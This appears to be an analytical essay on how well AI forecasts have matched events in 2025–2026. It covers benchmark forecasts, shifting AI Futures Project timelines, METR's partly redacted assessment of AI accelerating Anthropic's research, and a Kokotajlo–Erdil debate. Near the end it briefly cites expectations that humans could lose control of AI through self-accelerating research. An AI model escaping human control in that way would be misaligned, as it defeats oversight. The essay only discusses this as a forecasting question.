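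Part of the later rise may come from changes to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update corrected errors in 42% of the problems, so the 94% score is not on quite the same test that people had forecast. But the 40% score came before the update, and it already exceeded what Todd had forecast for a year later.

Some prediction markets forecast progress on FrontierMath better than others. In May 2026, traders on a market tracked by Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027* put the chance of that happening at about 23%, four months before an AI model reached 90%. But in July 2025, traders on a small market shown in Mantic's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* considered 2026 the most likely year for a score of 80%, with a probability of 41%.

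The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of very hard programming problems, proved wrong even sooner. The median expert didn't expect AI to reach 33% until the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute closed that survey on 20 December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% before the institute published the results. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025. A commenter on the institute's report pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 53% would mean eight. The best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. The experts clearly underestimated the pace of progress, but such a small test exaggerates how much AI improved.

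Most of the forecasters Todd looked at expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach about three hours by the end of 2026. It reached that level in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which seemed on track in October.

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, around the start of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so the group had unusually short timelines.

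| Measure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: security competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
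| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

### Money, work and the wider economy

Revenue grew even faster than these enthusiasts expected. Some of their error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure that was several months old. But Epoch AI found that many respondents had assumed revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Revenue exceeded forecasts again in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high.

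Todd also counts the use of AI at work as faster than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But a later revision to the starting figure makes this example less clear. Murphy and colleagues explain that they had shown the panel an estimate of 2% for November 2024, which a later version of the same research raised to about 4.1%. Someone who started from 2% and forecast 4% expected use to double. If 4.1% is right, use grew by about 40%, so the forecasters overestimated the growth even though they underestimated the level.

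Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, finds that they were right. AI has, however, added to growth through spending on data centres and equipment. Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the AI boom accounted for about half of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That spending reflects investors' expectations and is little evidence of how AI has affected productivity so far.

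An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar split. Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated the growth of computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. In the 2025 survey, public concern about AI also grew much less than people expected. So the claim that everyone underestimates AI holds best for its performance on tests and, lately, for customer spending on it.

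### The mathematics miss

The largest forecasting error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, of which mathematicians had solved only one. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

Twenty-one months later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd notes that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

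The researchers' date of 2054 is also hard to reconcile with the 50% date of 2042 that Portfolio reported for high-level machine intelligence in the same survey. Together, the dates imply that AI would surpass every working mathematician and then take another twelve years to solve a famous problem. They don't strictly contradict each other, since AI could be better than people and still fail where people have failed, but they do suggest that few respondents had thought through how AI would progress.

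Other groups did less badly, though their questions were not quite the same. LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one, which is easier than solving it alone. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter gave more than 81%. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027.

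Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) shows a median of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. That question requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof after peer review, which alone can take years. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made one of the few forecasts that came close. Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise doesn't prove that 10% was unreasonable. It is more useful to look at why the forecasts were low. The problems' history offered little help, since people had solved only one in 25 years and nobody knew how to apply that rate to AI. When the interviewer raises this difficulty in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster answers that the question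 hadn't felt harder than others, but that only the results would show whether it was.

Todd says he was wrong because he didn't expect AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea. Many sceptics make the second argument about AI in general. In mathematics, the gap turned out to be small, or at least AI crossed it quickly.

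But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check a proof, so a model can learn by trial and error on a vast number of problems. Nobody can check a business strategy or a new research programme in this way. This forecasting error is strong evidence that experts can be wrong by decades about work with checkable results, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

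Kokotajlo became known for his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2025 that someone who didn't notice the publication date might take it for a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the years since. His later forecasts have moved a lot, first away from 2027 and then back to it.

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Lifland's was 2030 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. When the group released its new forecasting model in December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The Independent reported that the model put superintelligence in 2034, and quoted Kokotajlo as writing that events were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

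Within four months, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again, putting Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. One reason was METR's revised measurements, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he also reduced his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

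The August update brought the dates forward only slightly. At that point Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. In November, mainly because of METR's report on progress at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. So in eleven months Lifland went from expecting AI to take over coding in 2032 to expecting it to take over AI research, a harder task, in 2027.

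Forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, and it is mildly reassuring that these forecasts moved in both directions. A group that looked only for reasons to expect AI soon would not have published the later dates of December 2025. But anyone who had planned around those dates would have had to redo their plans within a year. Even good forecasters' medians currently move by years within months, so a plan that works only if the latest median is right is a poor one. The full probability ranges have held up better. For example, Kokotajlo's early-2026 range for TED-AI already included 2027.

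The group has also not established why its model made the speedup METR estimated look so unlikely. Whatever the model got wrong could make the new dates too early or too late, which is a reason to treat them as tentative too.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the revision goes in the right direction but too far, and puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns that a small difference in how fast progress accelerates makes a large difference to the date. He also thinks many people who changed their minds in November were reacting late to things the AI companies had been saying for months.

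### AI 2027 against events

By August 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate of how fast events were moving from about 65% of the speed of *AI 2027* to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that speed, or in early 2028 at 60%.

Individual predictions varied widely around the average. Revenue is well ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was around $65 billion by then, according to Todd. In August the scenario's writers thought the early-2026 chapter, about the automation of coding, had been very close. They judged the mid-2026 chapter a miss because they saw no sign that the Chinese government had brought the country's AI projects together and made computing power a priority, as the chapter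 describes. Their largest error was about public attention, which has grown much less than in the scenario.

Public attention is a debatable measure to include, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people worry about it. Leaving it out would raise the estimated speed. The authors also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping AI research when the scenario began, so progress on that measure now looks further behind. They have reasons for these choices, but they are evaluating their own forecast, and someone else could reasonably arrive at a different percentage.

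By November, the measure that matters most to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, had gone from behind schedule to ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right about Anthropic, the speedup is at a level the scenario reaches five months later.

This measure matters because it tests the more controversial claim that sets *AI 2027* apart, that AI research will keep speeding itself up. For 2025 and most of 2026, the scenario describes AI getting steadily better at coding and earning more money. Someone who expected those trends to continue through 2026 and then flatten out would have scored about as well. The claim about AI research mostly concerns 2027, so a good score up to August 2026 is little evidence for it.

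### Do good benchmark forecasts support short timelines?

Forecasting next year's benchmark scores and forecasting a SAR seem to be largely separate skills. In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly better than people who expected it by then, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Epoch AI illustrates why with the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who differ crucially in how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI. The scores alone therefore can't settle their argument.

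In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-range dangers. Those who were most accurate on the short-range questions were about as worried about AI as the other participants.

Forecasters predicted almost exactly how well AI would score by the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research tasks, but their success told us very little about when AI would replace a research team. AI scored 1.13, which is above the human expert baseline, yet AI companies still needed their researchers. The test has seven tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many projects running at once.

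The mathematics results are the best evidence on the other side. AI mastered FrontierMath and solved a Millennium problem in the same month, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss the test scores as unrelated to real mathematics. High scores seem to predict real achievement when the real task closely resembles the test and a computer can check the answer. Much of the coding in AI research meets both conditions, but a SAR also has to choose research directions, a task that meets neither very well.

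### Will forecasters be too slow again?

Recent forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, so moving every forecast earlier can seem reasonable, and the survey results make it seem more so. Portfolio reports that the researchers' 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2059 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 17 years earlier over the next two rounds. Each round surveyed a new sample, but when a group's forecasts keep moving in the same direction, its members are probably reacting too slowly to the evidence.

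The recent misses, though, are mostly evidence of a single mistake. Todd traces most of his errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Other forecasters who expected a return to the old trend would have underestimated progress in mathematics, coding and time horizons at once. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected this mistake, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Correcting a forecast like his again for the earlier misses would count the same evidence twice.

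Forecasters can also go wrong by trusting a fast trend too much, as the 2025 respondents did with SWE-bench Verified. The latest report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI found that few people had predicted where AI would be today. But it also concluded that the growth in computing power and data behind the last five years of progress is running into limits (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*).

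Simple trend extrapolation deserves more trust than a general rule about bias. In the tournament, individual forecasters could not beat an algorithm that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not beat the algorithm either. This is partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly. The result still suggests starting from the current trend and departing from it, in either direction, only for a specific reason.

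### Which forecasts people remember

The record looks quite different depending on who selects the forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four misses were all too optimistic:

- the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete
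- Anthropic head Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Todd nonetheless concludes that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. The Ledger marks a prediction as missed whether it comes true a year late or never, so the two verdicts are compatible for claims like Amodei's but harder to reconcile for Musk's. Both lists are short, and whoever chose the predictions already knew the outcomes of many of them. Schmidt's forecast about mathematics has the same problem, since we remember it only because it came true.

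Scoring forecasts early can mislead, even if the list was fixed in advance, because underestimates of progress can show up before overestimates. A forecast that AI will reach 75% on a test by 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030. The forecasts the panel missed for 2030 on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, and the researchers' forecast of 2054 for mathematics, could so far have been proved wrong only by progress faster than predicted.

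The 2025 survey avoids this problem because all its questions asked about the same date. The median forecast was too low on two of its five benchmarks, too high on one and almost exactly right on the other two. This record is much more balanced than Todd's headline suggests, though the forecasters already expected AI to move fast. Company leaders' predictions will soon face a similar test. Murphy and colleagues note that these leaders have predicted human-level or superhuman AI for some time between 2026 and 2029, and 2026 is nearly over.

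## How much should evidence from inside AI companies count?

The newest short timelines depend partly on evidence that the public can't see. Benchmark scores for released models are public, but only the company that built them knows how quickly its unreleased models are improving and how much AI contributes to that. On 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues used it to move their forecast of a SAR to 2027. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published report, so everyone else has to decide how far to trust a conclusion they can't check.

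### What METR saw

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's researchers did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of how the company used AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data, which also covered the efficiency of training methods and how much code staff produced. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for METR and commenting on its work.

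METR relied on records and interviews. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse requests, and it withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe.

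### From test scores to a doubling

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. Most, but not all, of the team shared this view, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

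The public part of the case rests mainly on test scores, combined in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of successive Claude models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the models behind this result finished training between July and October 2026 and that the public has never used them. They affect the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5 because METR's includes newer models.

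Other ways of analysing the scores give a wide range of answers.

| Estimate | Speedup since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Toby Ord's reading, with a one-off jump for Claude Mythos | 1.4 |

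The confidence interval makes the main figure look more certain than it is. Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about how hard the test tasks are relative to each other. METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. But according to Rodriguez, in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, most of METR's alternative analyses still came out at around two.

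METR offered two explanations for why the speedup looks smaller when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models, in which case the comparison understates its progress.

Ord's objection concerns Claude Mythos, which came from a much larger training run than its predecessors. A larger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability, and if that jump explains part of the rise, the underlying trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before. The newest unreleased models count somewhat against this reading, because they made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the test scores, which were the part of its evidence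 that Anthropic had allowed it to publish.

A figure of 1.4 would also be within METR's own range. So the public evidence supports the claim that Anthropic's progress on gradable tasks has sped up, but doesn't show whether the pace has doubled.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 comes from AI, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches the number Lifland and colleagues used in their model. The forecast of a SAR in 2027 therefore depends on METR's subjective guess as well as its measurements.

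METR reached the 80% partly by ruling out other explanations for the acceleration. It was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, and METR thought that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. But Rodriguez reports that such causes could not explain why the acceleration lasted. The timing also fits AI as the cause, since progress sped up around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

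The interviews mostly supported the same conclusion. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI, even though they had the evidence that readers lack.

AI was mostly helping people with their research and could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but staff described early signs of more independent work. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's own figures showed Claude doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision by August, up from almost none earlier in the year.

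METR lists reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be wrong in either direction. The estimate may be too low if some growth rates are still rising, if AI is about to take over more research tasks, or if the index understates the models' practical effects. It may be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, if the index favours tasks that a computer can check, or if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow.

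METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithmic ideas. It found no significant obstacle, but its view changed several times as it received more detail, and it said it was not confident in the result.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. In return, METR could freely state its broadest conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed material, and say whether any findings depended heavily on that material. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of possible obstacles and forecasts.

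Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its policy on dangerous capabilities, gave a fuller defence in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what was driving the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and give rivals a roadmap, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

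This is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method. It is less convincing for a summary measure, such as how much of the speedup remains after accounting for more staff and more experiments, because a rival could learn little from it about how to copy the speedup. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material is of each kind. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

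Readers have to trust that METR interpreted the hidden evidence well, that this evidence supports a doubling more strongly than the published test scores do, and that METR would have noticed if Anthropic had shown it an unrepresentative selection. METR said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. So someone else with the same 100 pages might have reached a different number.

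A company's published statement can be accurate and still leave out important information, as happened in August. Anthropic has set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Its public risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

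In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its public share offering, that it has crossed the threshold. That statement somewhat supports METR's view, though Anthropic based it partly on what it expected from its next models.

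### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

The most dramatic number in the assessment comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, which staff answered with emoji reactions. In October, they said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Their average answer was half that a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

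METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and its 2025 experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, helps explain why. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?"), sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. When allowed AI, most used the coding tool Cursor with one of two Claude models of the time.

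The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

This is weak evidence about how useful AI is in late 2026, because the tools are now much better and the study covered 16 people working on code they already knew well. It does show that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, said they did not yet have a good explanation for the gap.

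METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, but this became harder as AI improved. In February 2026 METR reported that its sample was probably skewed, partly because the keenest AI users chose not to take part and partly because it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, so METR could no longer reliably measure how long each task took. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than a year earlier, but its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

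In May, METR criticised a survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report. The problems included the sample size, the wording, the coarse questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. METR was therefore consistent in November when it gave little weight to the 12-fold figure, even though a high figure would have supported its conclusion.

Records of what people produce don't rely on memory, but they have other problems. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, and each implied that researchers were more than twice as productive. But he assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase in code is only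 a fourfold increase in work done. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

Even an accurate measure of personal productivity would not show how fast a company's models improve, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments, and the experiments may fail.

### More computing power for experiments

Economist Karthik Tadepalli first checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. Less than three weeks after the assessment appeared, he had changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR ruled out the wrong kind of computing power.

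An AI company uses some of its chips to train the models it will use or sell and others for experiments that test ideas. METR found that training compute had not grown faster than usual, but did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli estimates that progress would be 1.24 times as fast if experimental compute grew to twice its usual level and nothing else changed.

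He also thinks such growth is very likely. When AI lets researchers prepare more experiments, each extra chip becomes more valuable to them, so the company should give them more chips. Crediting nearly all the acceleration to AI requires assuming that Anthropic did not do this.

His second argument is that METR's result would require an implausibly large productivity gain. In his earlier check, he had assumed that AI made researchers seven times as fast, which in Greenblatt's model speeds up overall progress by about 1.6 times. He now finds that implausible because, by his calculation, it would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up the best AI models.

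The 98% figure follows if a team's speed grows only with the square root of its size, because people get in each other's way and some steps have to wait for others. A team then needs 49 times as many people to work seven times as fast. If AI provides that sevenfold speedup instead, one researcher in 49 could keep up the old pace, so the company could spare the other 98%.

OpenAI asked its researchers about this kind of trade. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same square-root rule, a team that can keep its pace with 60% of its staff would be about 1.3 times as fast with its full staff. In Greenblatt's model, this speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12.

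The two companies' figures rest on different comparisons. The Slack polls compared AI with no AI, while OpenAI's researchers compared the latest models with one from late 2025, which could already write a great deal of code. OpenAI's question is closer to what METR wanted to explain, since METR measured a change that began in October 2025. But it misses any gain that GPT-5.2 had already brought, it concerns a different company, and it is still a survey question. It does make people imagine giving up something valuable, so they are less likely to name a large multiple without thinking. Tadepalli suspects that few people who report being 12 times as productive would also say they were 1,100% more productive.

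If both of Tadepalli's adjustments are right and their effects multiply, experimental compute (a factor of 1.24) and AI (about 1.1) together make progress about 1.4 times as fast. That is enough to explain the lowest readings of the test scores, including Ord's, but not METR's figure of 1.9. Tadepalli expects that AI contributed a little more than the OpenAI survey implies. If METR's figure is right, his account is missing something else, which may or may not be in the redacted pages.

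In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that supports part of this objection. They found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, although they could not say how much came from AI. New methods can also speed up progress. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found that progress had accelerated on three of four public measures, and attributed this earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

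If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still an indirect cause of the faster progress. Whether the cause is direct or indirect matters for forecasts, because a company can double the share of its chips that it gives to experiments once or twice, but not indefinitely. The acceleration should fade sooner if more of it came from such a shift.

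Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind has caught up. If AI were now the main source of progress, the companies with the best internal models should be increasing their lead, yet DeepMind's recent Gemini models have closed much of the gap in public results. He admits that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind. He adds that METR studied only AI's effect on AI research, and that there is a separate dispute about whether superhuman AI research would soon lead to superhuman AI in other fields.

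### How AI performs on real work at OpenAI and Google

Naam's own objection starts from public company data. In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly AI success rates on internal tasks of various lengths. Google DeepMind later released similar figures, and OpenAI updated its own in November. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

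Estimates based on benchmark scores for the same kind of models are roughly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure, and six hours, 41 times the Google figure. Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster. If that accounts for a full factor of ten, a three- or fourfold gap remains. AI would close it in about two doublings, which take seven months at the recent rate of one every three and a half months.

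But Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If that continues, the gap will keep widening. This slower growth is the more serious problem for anyone who uses time horizons to predict when AI will run research projects alone.

It is less of a problem for METR's estimate. A researcher who gives AI dozens of 15-minute tasks a day can get much more done, and this was mainly how AI was helping at Anthropic. Naam's data also come from two other companies. Figures from daily work have a selection problem, because employees choose which tasks to give AI. If they give it harder tasks as it improves, its success rate may hardly change while its usefulness grows.

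Naam calls it irresponsible of Anthropic to withhold comparable data while saying that AI will soon double its pace of progress. OpenAI has shown that a company can publish detailed figures on how well AI does in its own research, though Anthropic may not have been able to safely publish everything METR saw.

### How far to move

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reader thought in October that there was a 30% chance that AI was making Anthropic's progress at least one and a half times as fast. If METR was three times as likely to reach its conclusion when this was true as when it was false, the reader's probability should rise to 56%. If METR was only 1.5 times as likely, the probability should rise to 39%. The quality of METR's access, its independence and the incentives of those involved all affect this ratio, and therefore how much a report like METR's should change someone's mind.

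METR had better access than any outside group had reported before, including to people who could explain the figures, which raises the ratio. But METR relied on data that Anthropic's staff had helped to collect and analyse, and it could not try the models, both of which lower the ratio.

Donations pay for METR's work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and Anthropic had no say over METR's conclusions. METR is independent in those respects, but it relies on AI companies for access and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

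Anthropic had reasons to want both a high number and a low one. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might value the company more highly if its AI was speeding up its own research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called in September for the industry to slow down, which a high number would support. But a number above two would mean that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold and had to introduce demanding security measures. These incentives may not cancel out, but they make it too simple to dismiss the result as marketing, especially since the company's public estimate in August was lower than METR's.

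METR's staff had not expected such a marked acceleration, because research tends to get harder as it advances and progress depends on computing power. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Evaluators who report something they had thought unlikely are less likely to have simply found what they were looking for.

METR's finding was less of a surprise to people who had followed Anthropic's own statements. Mowshowitz notes that the company had reported a speedup of at least 1.5 in the document for Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier, and 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. He changed his views only slightly. His complaint that others reacted late is too harsh on people who had doubted those figures because they came from the company and had no outside check until METR provided one.

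In the invented example, a reader who already gave the claim an 80% probability should move only to 92%, even with the higher ratio. Mowshowitz's small change and Greenblatt's large one can therefore both be reasonable responses to the same report. But the forecasts that changed because of METR's assessment add little evidence for anyone who has already taken that assessment into account.

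## Why do well-informed people still disagree?

People who have read the same reports and used the same AI systems still differ by a decade or more about when AI will take over most work. Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain only part of this disagreement. They note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

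Most of the remaining disagreement is about four cruxes, questions whose answers would move one side towards the other. They are whether present methods are good enough, whether automated AI research would keep speeding itself up, whether an AI that excels at research would soon excel at everything else, and how fast the economy would change.

### The debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil

Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast episode from 27 November, featured Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects slower progress. They disagreed most about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that it soon surpasses every human expert. Kokotajlo gave this a chance of over 50% before 2029. Patel's summary lists Erdil's figure as around 20%, and Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years.

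Some of the apparent disagreement was about words. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he expects people to lose control of AI in a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. His date of 2027, which he called slightly more likely than not, was for fully automating AI research. Erdil's median of 2040 was for full automation, a much broader milestone, so the 13-year gap overstates their disagreement.

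The forecasts are fairly close when they cover the same event over the same period. A 50% probability means even odds, and 20% means odds of four to one against. Erdil would therefore move from 20% to 50% after seeing evidence four times as likely if an explosion was coming as if it wasn't. If he started from 10%, he would need evidence nine times as likely.

Erdil's view has also moved. When Patel interviewed him earlier, under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades", his median for automating all remote work was 2045. His current 10–20% is not far below the 28% that Kokotajlo gave in early 2026 for TED-AI arriving by January 2029.

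Both men thought their probabilities were not hugely different. They agreed that under either forecast, society needs a workable plan for AI that could transform the world, and that antagonising China is unwise if a global treaty may be necessary. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, while Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

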